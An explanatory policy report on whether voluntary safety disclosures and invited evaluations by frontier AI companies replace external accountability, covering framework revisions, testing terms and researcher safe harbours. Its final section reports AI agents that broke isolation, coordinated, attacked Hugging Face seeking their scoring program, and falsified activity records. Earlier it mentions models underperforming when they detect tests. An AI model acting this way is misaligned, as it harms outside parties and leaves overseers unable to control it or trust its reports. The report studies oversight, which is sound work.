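# Whether Voluntary Transparency by AI Companies Replaces External Accountability

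## Transparency, accountability and how one could replace the other

Voluntary transparency by AI companies means publishing safety information about AI systems, or letting outsiders examine them, where no law requires it. External accountability means that a company must explain itself to an outside body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Suppose a company finds that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. With only voluntary transparency, the company can publish the finding and release the model anyway. A regulator with power over releases can forbid the release based on the same finding, although the public may learn just as much in either case.

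Frontier AI companies are the few firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose models. They write many of their disclosures themselves. A safety framework lists the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and in a statement on the Paris AI summit of early 2025 it welcomed commitments from over 16 companies to follow similar plans. A system card accompanies a single model and reports what the company tested and found. Some companies also invite a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models or reviews safety practices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) went further, announcing that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive access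 much like an employee's.

A case from May 2025 resembles the imagined one. Safety evaluators had found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons, and Anthropic's chief scientist told the press so. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounted that the company released the model under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic did act on the result, but the United States had no binding rules for frontier models, and Anthropic itself chose the safeguards and judged them good enough.

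### What accountability requires

Politicians and companies use the word "accountability" loosely, often as a synonym for openness. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on the institutions of the European Union, defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

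Those consequences can include fines and prosecutions, but Bovens also counts a veto over the actor's decisions, pressure on a minister to resign, and the kind of publicity that destroyed one European commissioner's career. The forum must be able to impose consequences, but it does not have to do so every time. If no consequences are possible, Bovens sees only the "non-committal provision of information".

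A published test result meets little of this definition. The company has informed the public, and may also explain and justify its conduct in a careful system card, but Bovens wants an account directed at a specific forum, and a system card is addressed to nobody in particular. Publication is also voluntary, so the company can choose how much to disclose and when. In 2025, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any safety test results, and OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. Journalists and researchers can ask about such gaps, but the company does not have to answer them or act on their judgement. The only consequence they can impose is embarrassment, which some companies mind more than others. Bovens calls openness a prerequisite for accountability because it may give a forum the information it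 needs, but he does not consider it sufficient.

The political scientist Jonathan Fox made the same point in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (2007) by distinguishing two kinds of each. Transparency is "opaque" when the information an institution releases does not reveal how it really behaves, and "clear" when outsiders can use that information to judge its performance reliably. Accountability is "soft" when the institution must answer for its conduct, and "hard" when sanctions or remedies can follow. Clear transparency overlaps with soft accountability, because an institution that has to produce real answers is already partly answerable. Hard accountability does not follow from disclosure and requires someone with power to intervene. Fox also observed that transparency works through shame, so it may not affect the shameless.

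Some of what AI companies publish is opaque transparency in Fox's sense. For example, OpenAI published results from tests of whether its o1-preview model could assist with biological weapons. An independent analyst quoted by Transformer studied the multiple-choice questions in those tests and could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk". The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

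Even clear information may not lead to accountability. *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability* (Meehan, 2023) calls the link between transparency and accountability "tenuous". People often do not know what they want to find out about a problem. When a company does disclose information, they may lack the background to understand it, or the detail that matters may be buried in the fine print. Meehan's argument covers compulsory as well as voluntary disclosure, so it also applies to laws that only require companies to publish. Such a law stops companies from staying silent but can still leave the release decision to them. Meehan proposed a funded agency that would commission independent audits and could fine both companies and the people who run them.

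Two features of Bovens's analysis favor the companies. First, he accepts that an actor can voluntarily take on the obligation to account for itself, for instance by submitting to an audit. He doubts, however, how often such arrangements amount to full accountability, because the power to judge and to sanction is frequently missing. Second, he describes an intermediate case, which he calls diagonal accountability. Ombudsmen and audit offices usually cannot punish anyone, but they can investigate and make their findings public, and a parliament or minister can act on those findings.

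An evaluator inside an AI company looks much like an ombudsman. Anthropic explained its October decision by saying that it wants to be "publicly accountable" but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are to see this unpublished material and report reasoned conclusions. Their work adds questioning and judgement, which a system card does not provide. The comparison with an ombudsman holds only to the extent that a public authority can step in with sanctions when the voluntary arrangement fails.

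Bovens wrote about public bodies, which exercise power that voters have delegated. A private company has received no such mandate, so his democratic argument for accountability does not fully apply to it. His definition of accountability still applies to companies, because courts and professional tribunals hold people to account without having delegated anything to them.

### The control claim and the pressure claim

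Critics of voluntary transparency tend to make two claims together. The control claim is that outsiders see more, but the company still chooses what to build and when to release it. The pressure claim is that voluntary transparency weakens the demand for binding rules, so a law that might have passed does not.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was mainly concerned with control. He was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had proposed in September 2026 that companies slow AI development and admit permanent outside evaluators. Karpf agreed that commercial racing is dangerous but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He was willing to assume that Amodei's worry was genuine, and the concern about control does not depend on bad faith, since a sincere company can still keep every decision to itself. Apollo Research, which tests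 models for deceptive behaviour, raised a similar concern in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It welcomed the new access but warned that this "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in companies' decisions.

"Control" is a broader term than "accountability". Bovens uses "accountability" only for procedures in which an actor explains its conduct, mostly after the event, while "control" also covers orders, incentives and laws that steer conduct beforehand. A regulator that can stop a release has control, and it also holds the company to account if the company must first justify the release and answer questions about it.

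The pressure claim is about politics outside the company. A legislature has limited time, and an industry that already publishes its test results can look like a less urgent case. Economists who model this use the term "forestalling" for pre-emptive voluntary action that reduces the chance of binding regulation. Scholars of authoritarian regimes have a related idea, that rulers share a little power in order to keep the rest. The same outcome can also arise without calculation. U4, an anti-corruption resource centre in Norway, noted in a 2018 review that institutions often respond to demands for accountability with more transparency, assuming that accountability will follow. At the US Senate hearing on AI in May 2023 that prompted Meehan's article, senators and witnesses suggested licences and mandatory tests, but transparency seemed to please everyone. It costs little and appeals to both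 parties. Transformer's case for more disclosure recommends it partly as "much lighter-touch than actual regulation", which is a fair argument for asking companies to publish more but also gives a reluctant legislator a reason to stop there.

A voluntary measure can substitute for external accountability in two ways. It may reduce the demand for rules, or officials who still want accountability may accept the measure in its place.

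The control claim can be true while the pressure claim is false. For example, a company could publish an alarming result and still release its model as planned, while the result frightens legislators into passing a statute. The opposite combination is rarer but possible. A company could sign a contract giving an outside evaluator a real veto over releases. The control claim is then false, at least while the contract lasts. If legislators conclude that a statute is therefore unnecessary, the pressure claim is true, and the public depends on a contract that the parties could let lapse. Evidence for one claim therefore does little to support the other, so showing that a safety framework binds nobody does not show that it delayed a law.

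### The case for voluntary measures as a first step

Defenders of voluntary transparency argue that it complements external accountability by making it more likely or more effective. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers from AI but could not say what form they would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure would let scientists and the public watch the risks emerge, and legislators could later use that evidence to write precise rules. Anthropic therefore backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois. By June 2026 Amodei thought there was enough evidence to write such rules. He called for mandatory third-party testing of the largest models and for a government power to block releases that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity,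 biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that oversees aircraft safety.

Voluntary steps can make such a regime easier to set up. Evaluators who work with companies now are learning how tests go wrong, and an agency would need people with that knowledge. Outside experts also catch mistakes. Transformer suggests that they might have spotted the flattering behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in an update to GPT-4o. Legislators can also require documents that companies already write. After the Paris summit, Anthropic asked governments to do roughly that, by enforcing the transparency of the safety plans companies had adopted. In the September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted companies to set standards "in parallel with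 the regulatory route", because laws take time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, listed proposed principles for legislation alongside the steps Anthropic had voluntarily taken towards them.

Amodei has a stake in the matter, but others without one have made similar arguments. Transformer cites the AI governance researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who said that nobody can regulate deliberately while the public, and even many experts, have no idea what companies are building.

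The complement view is mainly an answer to the pressure claim. Amodei's proposal includes a good deal of concession on control, since he would have little reason to ask for a power to block releases if disclosure already provided one. Amodei writes that transparency laws and similar measures "felt like all that was possible" at the time, and the main dispute is over what would have happened without these measures. If he is right, they displaced nothing, because nothing stronger was available. A proponent of the pressure claim would reply that stronger rules may have been unattainable partly because companies were already volunteering so much.

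### Five questions about control and one about pressure

Whether an opening moves control depends on its terms, and five questions bring these out.

1. Who sets the scope? Whoever picks the subject and the examiner can keep an awkward topic off the list. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, a concern that experts raised in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.
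2. Who controls access? An evaluator can judge only what it gets to see, and a company can withhold records, systems or conversations with staff.
3. Who decides on publication? Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three planned tiers of access need the company's approval to publish, CNA reported. Those on the higher tiers do not, though the company can still require redactions.
4. What must follow a bad finding? The company may have to stop, or to reply in writing, or to do nothing.
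5. Who can change or end the arrangement? In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 safety level by the time it reached ASL-3. When Obsolete asked about that promise in 2025, a spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to a revision that the company had made itself.

Scope and access determine how well a forum can inform itself, and publication determines whether anyone else learns its judgement. The question about bad findings is Bovens's test of consequences, while the question about changing or ending the arrangement tests whether the company is under any obligation. An arrangement can easily do well on some of these questions and badly on others. For example, an evaluator might be free to publish whatever it likes about a company that need not change anything in response. That would be a real gain in openness, but it would not affect the release decision.

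The sixth question is whether the company's voluntary transparency raised or lowered the pressure for binding rules. No contract or policy document can settle this, because the answer depends on how legislators, officials and voters would have behaved without that transparency. The evidence has to come from the timing of laws, what lobbyists and lawmakers said while a bill was under consideration, and experiments that show a voluntary measure to some people and not to others.

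## Safety frameworks that the companies write and revise themselves

The promises in a safety framework are conditional, and Anthropic (2026) called them "if-then" commitments when it announced version 3.0 of its framework. They matter for control because they state in advance what should happen after a bad test result, which a system card does not do.

### How one framework handles one risk

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, took effect in February 2026. Anthropic had amended it four times by July, when it published version 3.4. The policy covers several kinds of catastrophe, and the simplest example is one involving known types of chemical and biological weapons.

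The process starts with a threshold, which Anthropic sets at the point where an AI system could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

Anthropic then decides whether a model has reached the threshold. The policy contains no fixed test or pass mark, because Anthropic thinks it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle the question. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high. The company supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. It therefore applied the stricter safeguards as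 a precaution.

Those safeguards are the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic applied when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. They include classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous content. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and it has security controls to prevent theft of the model. In version 3.0, it promises not to weaken these protections.

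Staff draft a Risk Report, which sets out the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining danger, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of implementing the policy, then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. They need approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that rival models are dangerous anyway.

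Anthropic publishes the Risk Report every three to six months, with redactions for reasons that include public safety and privacy, but also trade secrets. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only if the report both omits information that a safety researcher would consider important and covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. A model could therefore cross the biological weapons threshold without triggering a mandatory review. The reviewer sees a nearly complete report and may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential details. But the reviewer receives the report up to a week after the board does and has 30 days to comment, by which time the two executives have already approved it.

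Anthropic, which keeps a public history of the policy's versions, tightened this arrangement in April (Anthropic, 2026). The trust can now request an outside review and must approve the reviewer.

### From the first frameworks to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published its original RSP in September 2023, two months after the White House announced a broader set of voluntary pledges by AI companies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, and Google DeepMind adopted a similar document within months. Anthropic had hoped for such a "race to the top", in which companies would copy each other's safeguards and these would become industry standards or inform laws.

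At the AI Seoul Summit of governments and companies in May 2024, a larger group of developers promised to publish their own frameworks. Twelve did so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the chip maker NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Naver. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that six others, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China, had still published nothing. The promise was voluntary, so no authority could compel them to publish. Two major Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had never made the promise.

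### What the twelve frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues also scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. Most of the team were at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it never mentioned and 100% on one it fully satisfied. Firm wording ("we will") earned higher scores than discretionary wording ("we may consider"). One researcher scored governance and another scored the rest, then two colleagues checked all the results for consistency. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so companies can identify where they disagree.

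Anthropic came first with 34%, for a version of the RSP that predated the 2026 rewrite. OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8%. These scores look worse than they are because the benchmark comes from industries that have managed risks for decades, and the researchers call it aspirational. The companies have less excuse for scoring below 54%, three times the median, because a company could have reached that score by copying the best clause already published on each criterion.

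The governance scores are the most relevant to control. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but very few described anyone who could object. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was 0%, seven companies scored 0% on internal audit, and only OpenAI and Naver documented a strong board committee for risk. No company promised to let outside evaluators write and publish their findings without interference.

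Stelling and colleagues read documents and did not inspect practice, so a company may have an effective audit department that its framework never mentions. A company can also promise more than it does. Elon Musk's company xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the equivalent of a system card. The scoring also depends more on whether a clause is present than on how good it is, so a company could earn a good mark for a precise threshold that it had set too high to catch anything. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Overall, they judge that current frameworks suit a company's own learning better than they suit external accountability.

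### How often companies change their promises, and whether they say so

Scores describe a framework at one moment, but companies revise these documents often. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of that revision an outsider could detect from the companies' announcements. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every retrievable public version of the twelve frameworks, along with the changelogs, blog posts or redlines (copies with every edit marked) in which the companies described their changes.

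Seven companies had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, splitting the earlier version in each pair into individual commitments and looking for each one in the later version. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly the company was bound, what it would disclose, or what consequence would follow. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

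In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation in place of that promise. The framework's twelve-item changelog omits this change, so Zhu coded it as a silent weakening.

In the eight pairs that came with an account of the revisions, companies failed to identify 64% of material changes clearly. For about half of these, the company named the general class of commitment but did not say what had changed. If such vague notices count as disclosure, the undisclosed share falls to 30%. Google DeepMind gave one such notice when it revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old text referred to progress accelerating "e.g. 2x" from the 2020–2024 rate. The new text dropped the number and the dates,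 while Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions.

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. That figure excludes 173 commitments that companies added. If every addition counted as an improvement, just under half of all changes would be for the worse. Some additions are surely minor, since Zhu counts statements that a company "may" do something as commitments, but the 75% still does not measure whether frameworks as a whole have become weaker.

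Companies also failed to clearly disclose 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. The gap almost disappears if vague notices count as disclosure, because companies were about as likely to mention a weakening as a strengthening but more likely to describe it in general terms.

The counts of silent changes call for some caution and are less reliable than the finding on the direction of change. Zhu was the only human coder. Claude models made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study, did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu settled the disputes. The models' coding closely matched the final coding on whether a commitment had become weaker, but matched it much less on whether a company had announced a change. A re-examination of disputed cases cut the lower estimate of silent changes from 53% to about 30%. Zhu also stresses that "silent"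 describes the public record and does not prove that a company intended to hide anything.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose about their models, shows a similar pattern. According to Zhu's summary of the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions, transparency first improved and then declined.

### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

The largest revision Zhu traced was also the most openly argued. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next safety level. Four versions of the policy show how the wording changed.

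| Version | Wording | When it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Whenever Anthropic's ability to build models outran its ability to follow its safety procedures |
| 2.0, October 2024 | "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" | When a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not implement at once |
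| 2.2, May 2025 | "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | When a model in training matched one that already required that standard |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | When Anthropic has, or will soon have, an exceptionally capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close |

Anthropic began to weaken its promise to pause in 2024, when it allowed itself to use interim measures instead. In the changelog for that version of its framework, the company said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Until 2026, the framework still required it to pause training in narrower circumstances.

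Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it holds a clear lead, it must delay until it no longer believes the lead is significant. If all competitors with comparable models can show strong safety measures, it must delay until it matches them. Neither requirement covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is when commercial pressure to skip safeguards would be greatest. In April the company added a clarification that it may pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not oblige it to do so.

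Anthropic gave three connected reasons. First, its tests often cannot establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, which makes it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later models may be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

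Anthropic said it could have kept the old promise and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance was easy. It rejected this option because it thought it would betray the policy's purpose. Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, but a spokesperson called that promise outdated in 2025. The company now acknowledged that its higher levels were still "largely undefined", and it stopped using fixed lists of safeguards for future models.

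Stelling and colleagues note that some researchers object to such clauses because, when companies tie their standards to one another's conduct, those standards can fall together. Each company that lowers its safeguards also lowers the baseline for its rivals. The RSP already contained a milder clause of this kind before 2026, as did the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in favor of relative standards that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals are less careful. Both arguments have some merit, but both lead to the same problem, which is that Anthropic alone judges whether it is in the lead and whether its competitors are safe, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know.

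Anthropic's openness about the change was also limited. Stelling and colleagues credit it with giving extensive public reasons, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for their own weakened clauses. But Zhu found that the announcement and related material, at more than 14,000 words, did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes. Readers could learn from this account that the unconditional pause was gone, but not that Anthropic had also dropped a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published redlines for several smaller revisions but not for this one.

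In the same document, Anthropic concedes that the best way to apply its recommendations across the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Third parties in that role would come close to Bovens's definition of a forum.

### Whether publication makes a promise costly to break

Defenders of frameworks can reply that a promise can influence a company without being legally binding. A company that breaks a published commitment may lose the trust of customers, recruits and regulators, so it will try to avoid doing so. If this is right, companies should have handled some releases differently because of their frameworks.

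Anthropic's best example is the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic says it developed more accurate classifiers to comply with its own rule, and that the policy made safeguards a requirement for launching a model. Anthropic has an interest in making this claim, but the claim is specific and the classifiers exist. The rule changed the conditions under which Claude Opus 4 was released.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which it activated later that month. The standard had required protection against every kind of insider except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic published the amendment with a redline, but the standard it met was easier than the one it had promised a few weeks earlier.

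OpenAI's record is also mixed. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its framework. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level and that a release would need stronger safeguards. The new monitoring needed to comply used about 20% more computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. As the headline indicates, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while Astra approached the Critical level.

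OpenAI loosened its safety framework in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously said that it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The revised framework allowed it to release "high-risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. OpenAI also said that it would consider releasing a model with a "critical" risk if a rival had released a similar one. It listed this last provision in its changelog and kept it after the press reported it.

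The strongest case of a company holding back is more recent. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI says it has paused internal training and withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is a real commercial sacrifice, but it came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI attributes its stricter requirements to that incident, so it is hard to say how much the published framework contributed to the decision.

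Other cases give less support to the reputational argument. Meta's framework once prescribed "Do not release" for a model above its high-risk threshold. The 2026 version prescribes "Deploy with mitigations" instead, and Meta announced the change. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and that the final framework in August contained no such thresholds.

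Even a company that is honest about its failings can be left to decide how to respond to them, as an older and smaller episode at Anthropic shows. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and admitted, among other lapses, that it had completed a set of evaluations three days late. It judged the risk minimal and then doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the old schedule had led to rushed tests. The change may well have been sensible, and a regulator could have reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic was judging its own missed deadline.

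These cases suggest that publication can affect which safeguards a company builds and perhaps how long it waits. They offer much less evidence that publication stops a company from changing a rule that has become inconvenient. Only changes that people notice can hurt a company's reputation, and Zhu's results show that many are hard to notice. Even the harm from an open reversal seems tolerable if the company explains itself and its competitors are reversing their rules too.

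### Who controls a framework

Each company decides which risks its framework covers. Most of the twelve frameworks cover two to four kinds of risk, and few explain why they omit the others. A company can also drop a risk from its framework later. Fortune reported that when OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it moved risks such as the use of its models in political campaigns into its terms of service.

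A framework gives outsiders access to models or records only if the company adds a promise of access, and most such promises are discretionary. The company also decides what to publish. Anthropic's policy is better than most on this point because outside reviewers may comment on whether its redactions are justified, though they cannot restore the missing text.

After a bad finding, the company itself makes the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and advises management, but management can decide without it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions, and the framework allows the board to reverse them. This is a real check on executives, but it remains within the organisation that profits from the release, and the board does not have to explain publicly why it chose not to intervene.

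A company can also rewrite its own framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic does not have to announce a new version before the day it takes effect. California and the European Union now limit this freedom somewhat by requiring large developers to maintain a framework and explain material changes to it. But Anthropic and OpenAI have each written separate documents for their legal duties, and OpenAI (2026) states that practices going beyond the law remain in its Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI can still withdraw those practices on its own.

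Frameworks have a better record of creating pressure for binding rules. Anthropic believes that they helped shape the laws in California and New York and the European code of practice, and GovAI describes them as a foundation for those rules. This is evidence that voluntary documents can lead to binding rules, at least where the rules require much the same document. But Anthropic also reports that safety had gained little traction in federal politics by early 2026, more than two years after it published the first framework. It had expected that detecting dangerous capabilities in its tests would help persuade governments to act, but it now says that the test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case.

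## Outside testing by invitation and the investigation of the Hugging Face attack

A company that tests its own models under its own framework is judging its own work, which is one reason to bring in third-party evaluators. These evaluators usually test a model before its release, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI also let outsiders investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

### The terms of pre-release testing

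OpenAI has invited outside testers since GPT-4. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the terms and includes excerpts from testers' contracts. Some testers review OpenAI's methods, and some are specialists who try the model and judge how much it would help a novice. Others are organisations that bring their own tests. Before the release of GPT-5, they examined whether the model could work alone for long periods, plan laboratory experiments, hack computer systems or deceive the people overseeing it.

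OpenAI decides how much access each tester gets. By default, it gives testers the version of a model intended for the public. When it thinks a test needs more, it may supply a version without safeguards, or one trained to answer any request, however harmful. It let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Reading this text can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming because it has detected a test, which may not be clear from its answers alone.

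Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the published contract excerpts require them to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research based on their work. The confidential material includes everything an unreleased model produces, the tester's own results and the contract terms. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo Research and others. But the excerpts do not limit its grounds for refusing approval. One excerpt lifts most confidentiality duties after two years, by which time newer models have usually replaced the tested model.

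Nothing in the excerpts obliges OpenAI to act on a worrying result, but it sometimes responds to its testers. Before releasing gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone could download and modify, it asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the worst that a malicious user could do with them. OpenAI changed parts of its method in response and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Publishing such an answer is part of what Bovens expects from an accountable actor, but OpenAI was free not to do so.

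Testing terms vary between companies. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, asked companies how one of their models had been tested. xAI answered that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. Zhipu AI answered that it had, but declined to name the testers. The terms it reported were more generous than OpenAI's, with over three weeks of access, no cap on queries and, for at least some testers, freedom to publish without approval. But Zhipu also wrote that it "intend[s]" to share its model with testers, so some of these answers may describe plans.

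OpenAI's answers were about its o3 model. The longest continuous access any tester had was over two weeks, and OpenAI capped the number of queries. Testers could freely publish findings from the released model, but they needed approval to publish anything from before the release. OpenAI also had the "final say" on what went into the system card.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model in 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to five business days, and that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. The public knows about this shortfall because SecureBio disclosed it under that standard. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher,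 told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

### Uninvited researchers and government institutes

Once a company has released a model, anyone can test it without signing such a contract. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model will give dangerous instructions has to ask for them, and companies' terms of service usually forbid that. The company can suspend the researcher's account, and it might also sue for breach of contract or rely on US laws against unauthorised access to computers and bypassing digital locks. Even if no company sues, a cautious university may advise its staff not to take the risk.

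In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked companies for a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows rules for responsible disclosure. They also asked for a technical safe harbour, which would protect such researchers from losing their accounts. Companies could let independent bodies such as universities decide who qualifies, or give suspended researchers a proper appeal.

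Under the proposal, a company could no longer exclude critics from testing simply by not inviting them. Researchers would not get access before release, when a bad finding can still prevent harm. A company's promise also does not bind prosecutors, and unless legislators adopt the idea, each company can decide whether to make the promise.

Government institutes have tested models before release, but under voluntary agreements. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gave early versions of o3 to the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model's cyber and biological capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute tested o3 for cyber, chemical and biological risks, examined how well it could act autonomously, and tried an early version of its safeguards. Neither institute can forbid a release. Unlike private evaluators, they belong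 to governments that could act on the findings, but they too depend on the company for access.

### Small evaluators and large companies

Evaluators are much smaller than the companies they assess. CNBC (2026) reported that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. The field consists of a few dozen organisations. Funding is now growing quickly. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

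OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, argue that small organisations can come to depend on the companies whose products they assess. They cite research finding that such incentives push financial auditors towards conclusions that suit management. Their best-known example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

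METR avoids the most direct form of this problem by taking no payment from AI companies. But it has disclosed, NPR reported, that free computing and work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some METR staff have close personal relationships with company employees. Some of these ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear power and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers.

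An evaluator that replaces a company's fees with donations still needs the company's permission to test its unreleased models, and it may not be invited back if it offends the company.

### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability went beyond their assigned tasks and attacked Hugging Face. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own over an extended period.) On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three people investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were on METR's staff. Ryan Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, and took part as a METR contractor.

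*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about the program that scored their test, rather than the answers. Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Some also falsified small parts of the records of their activity.

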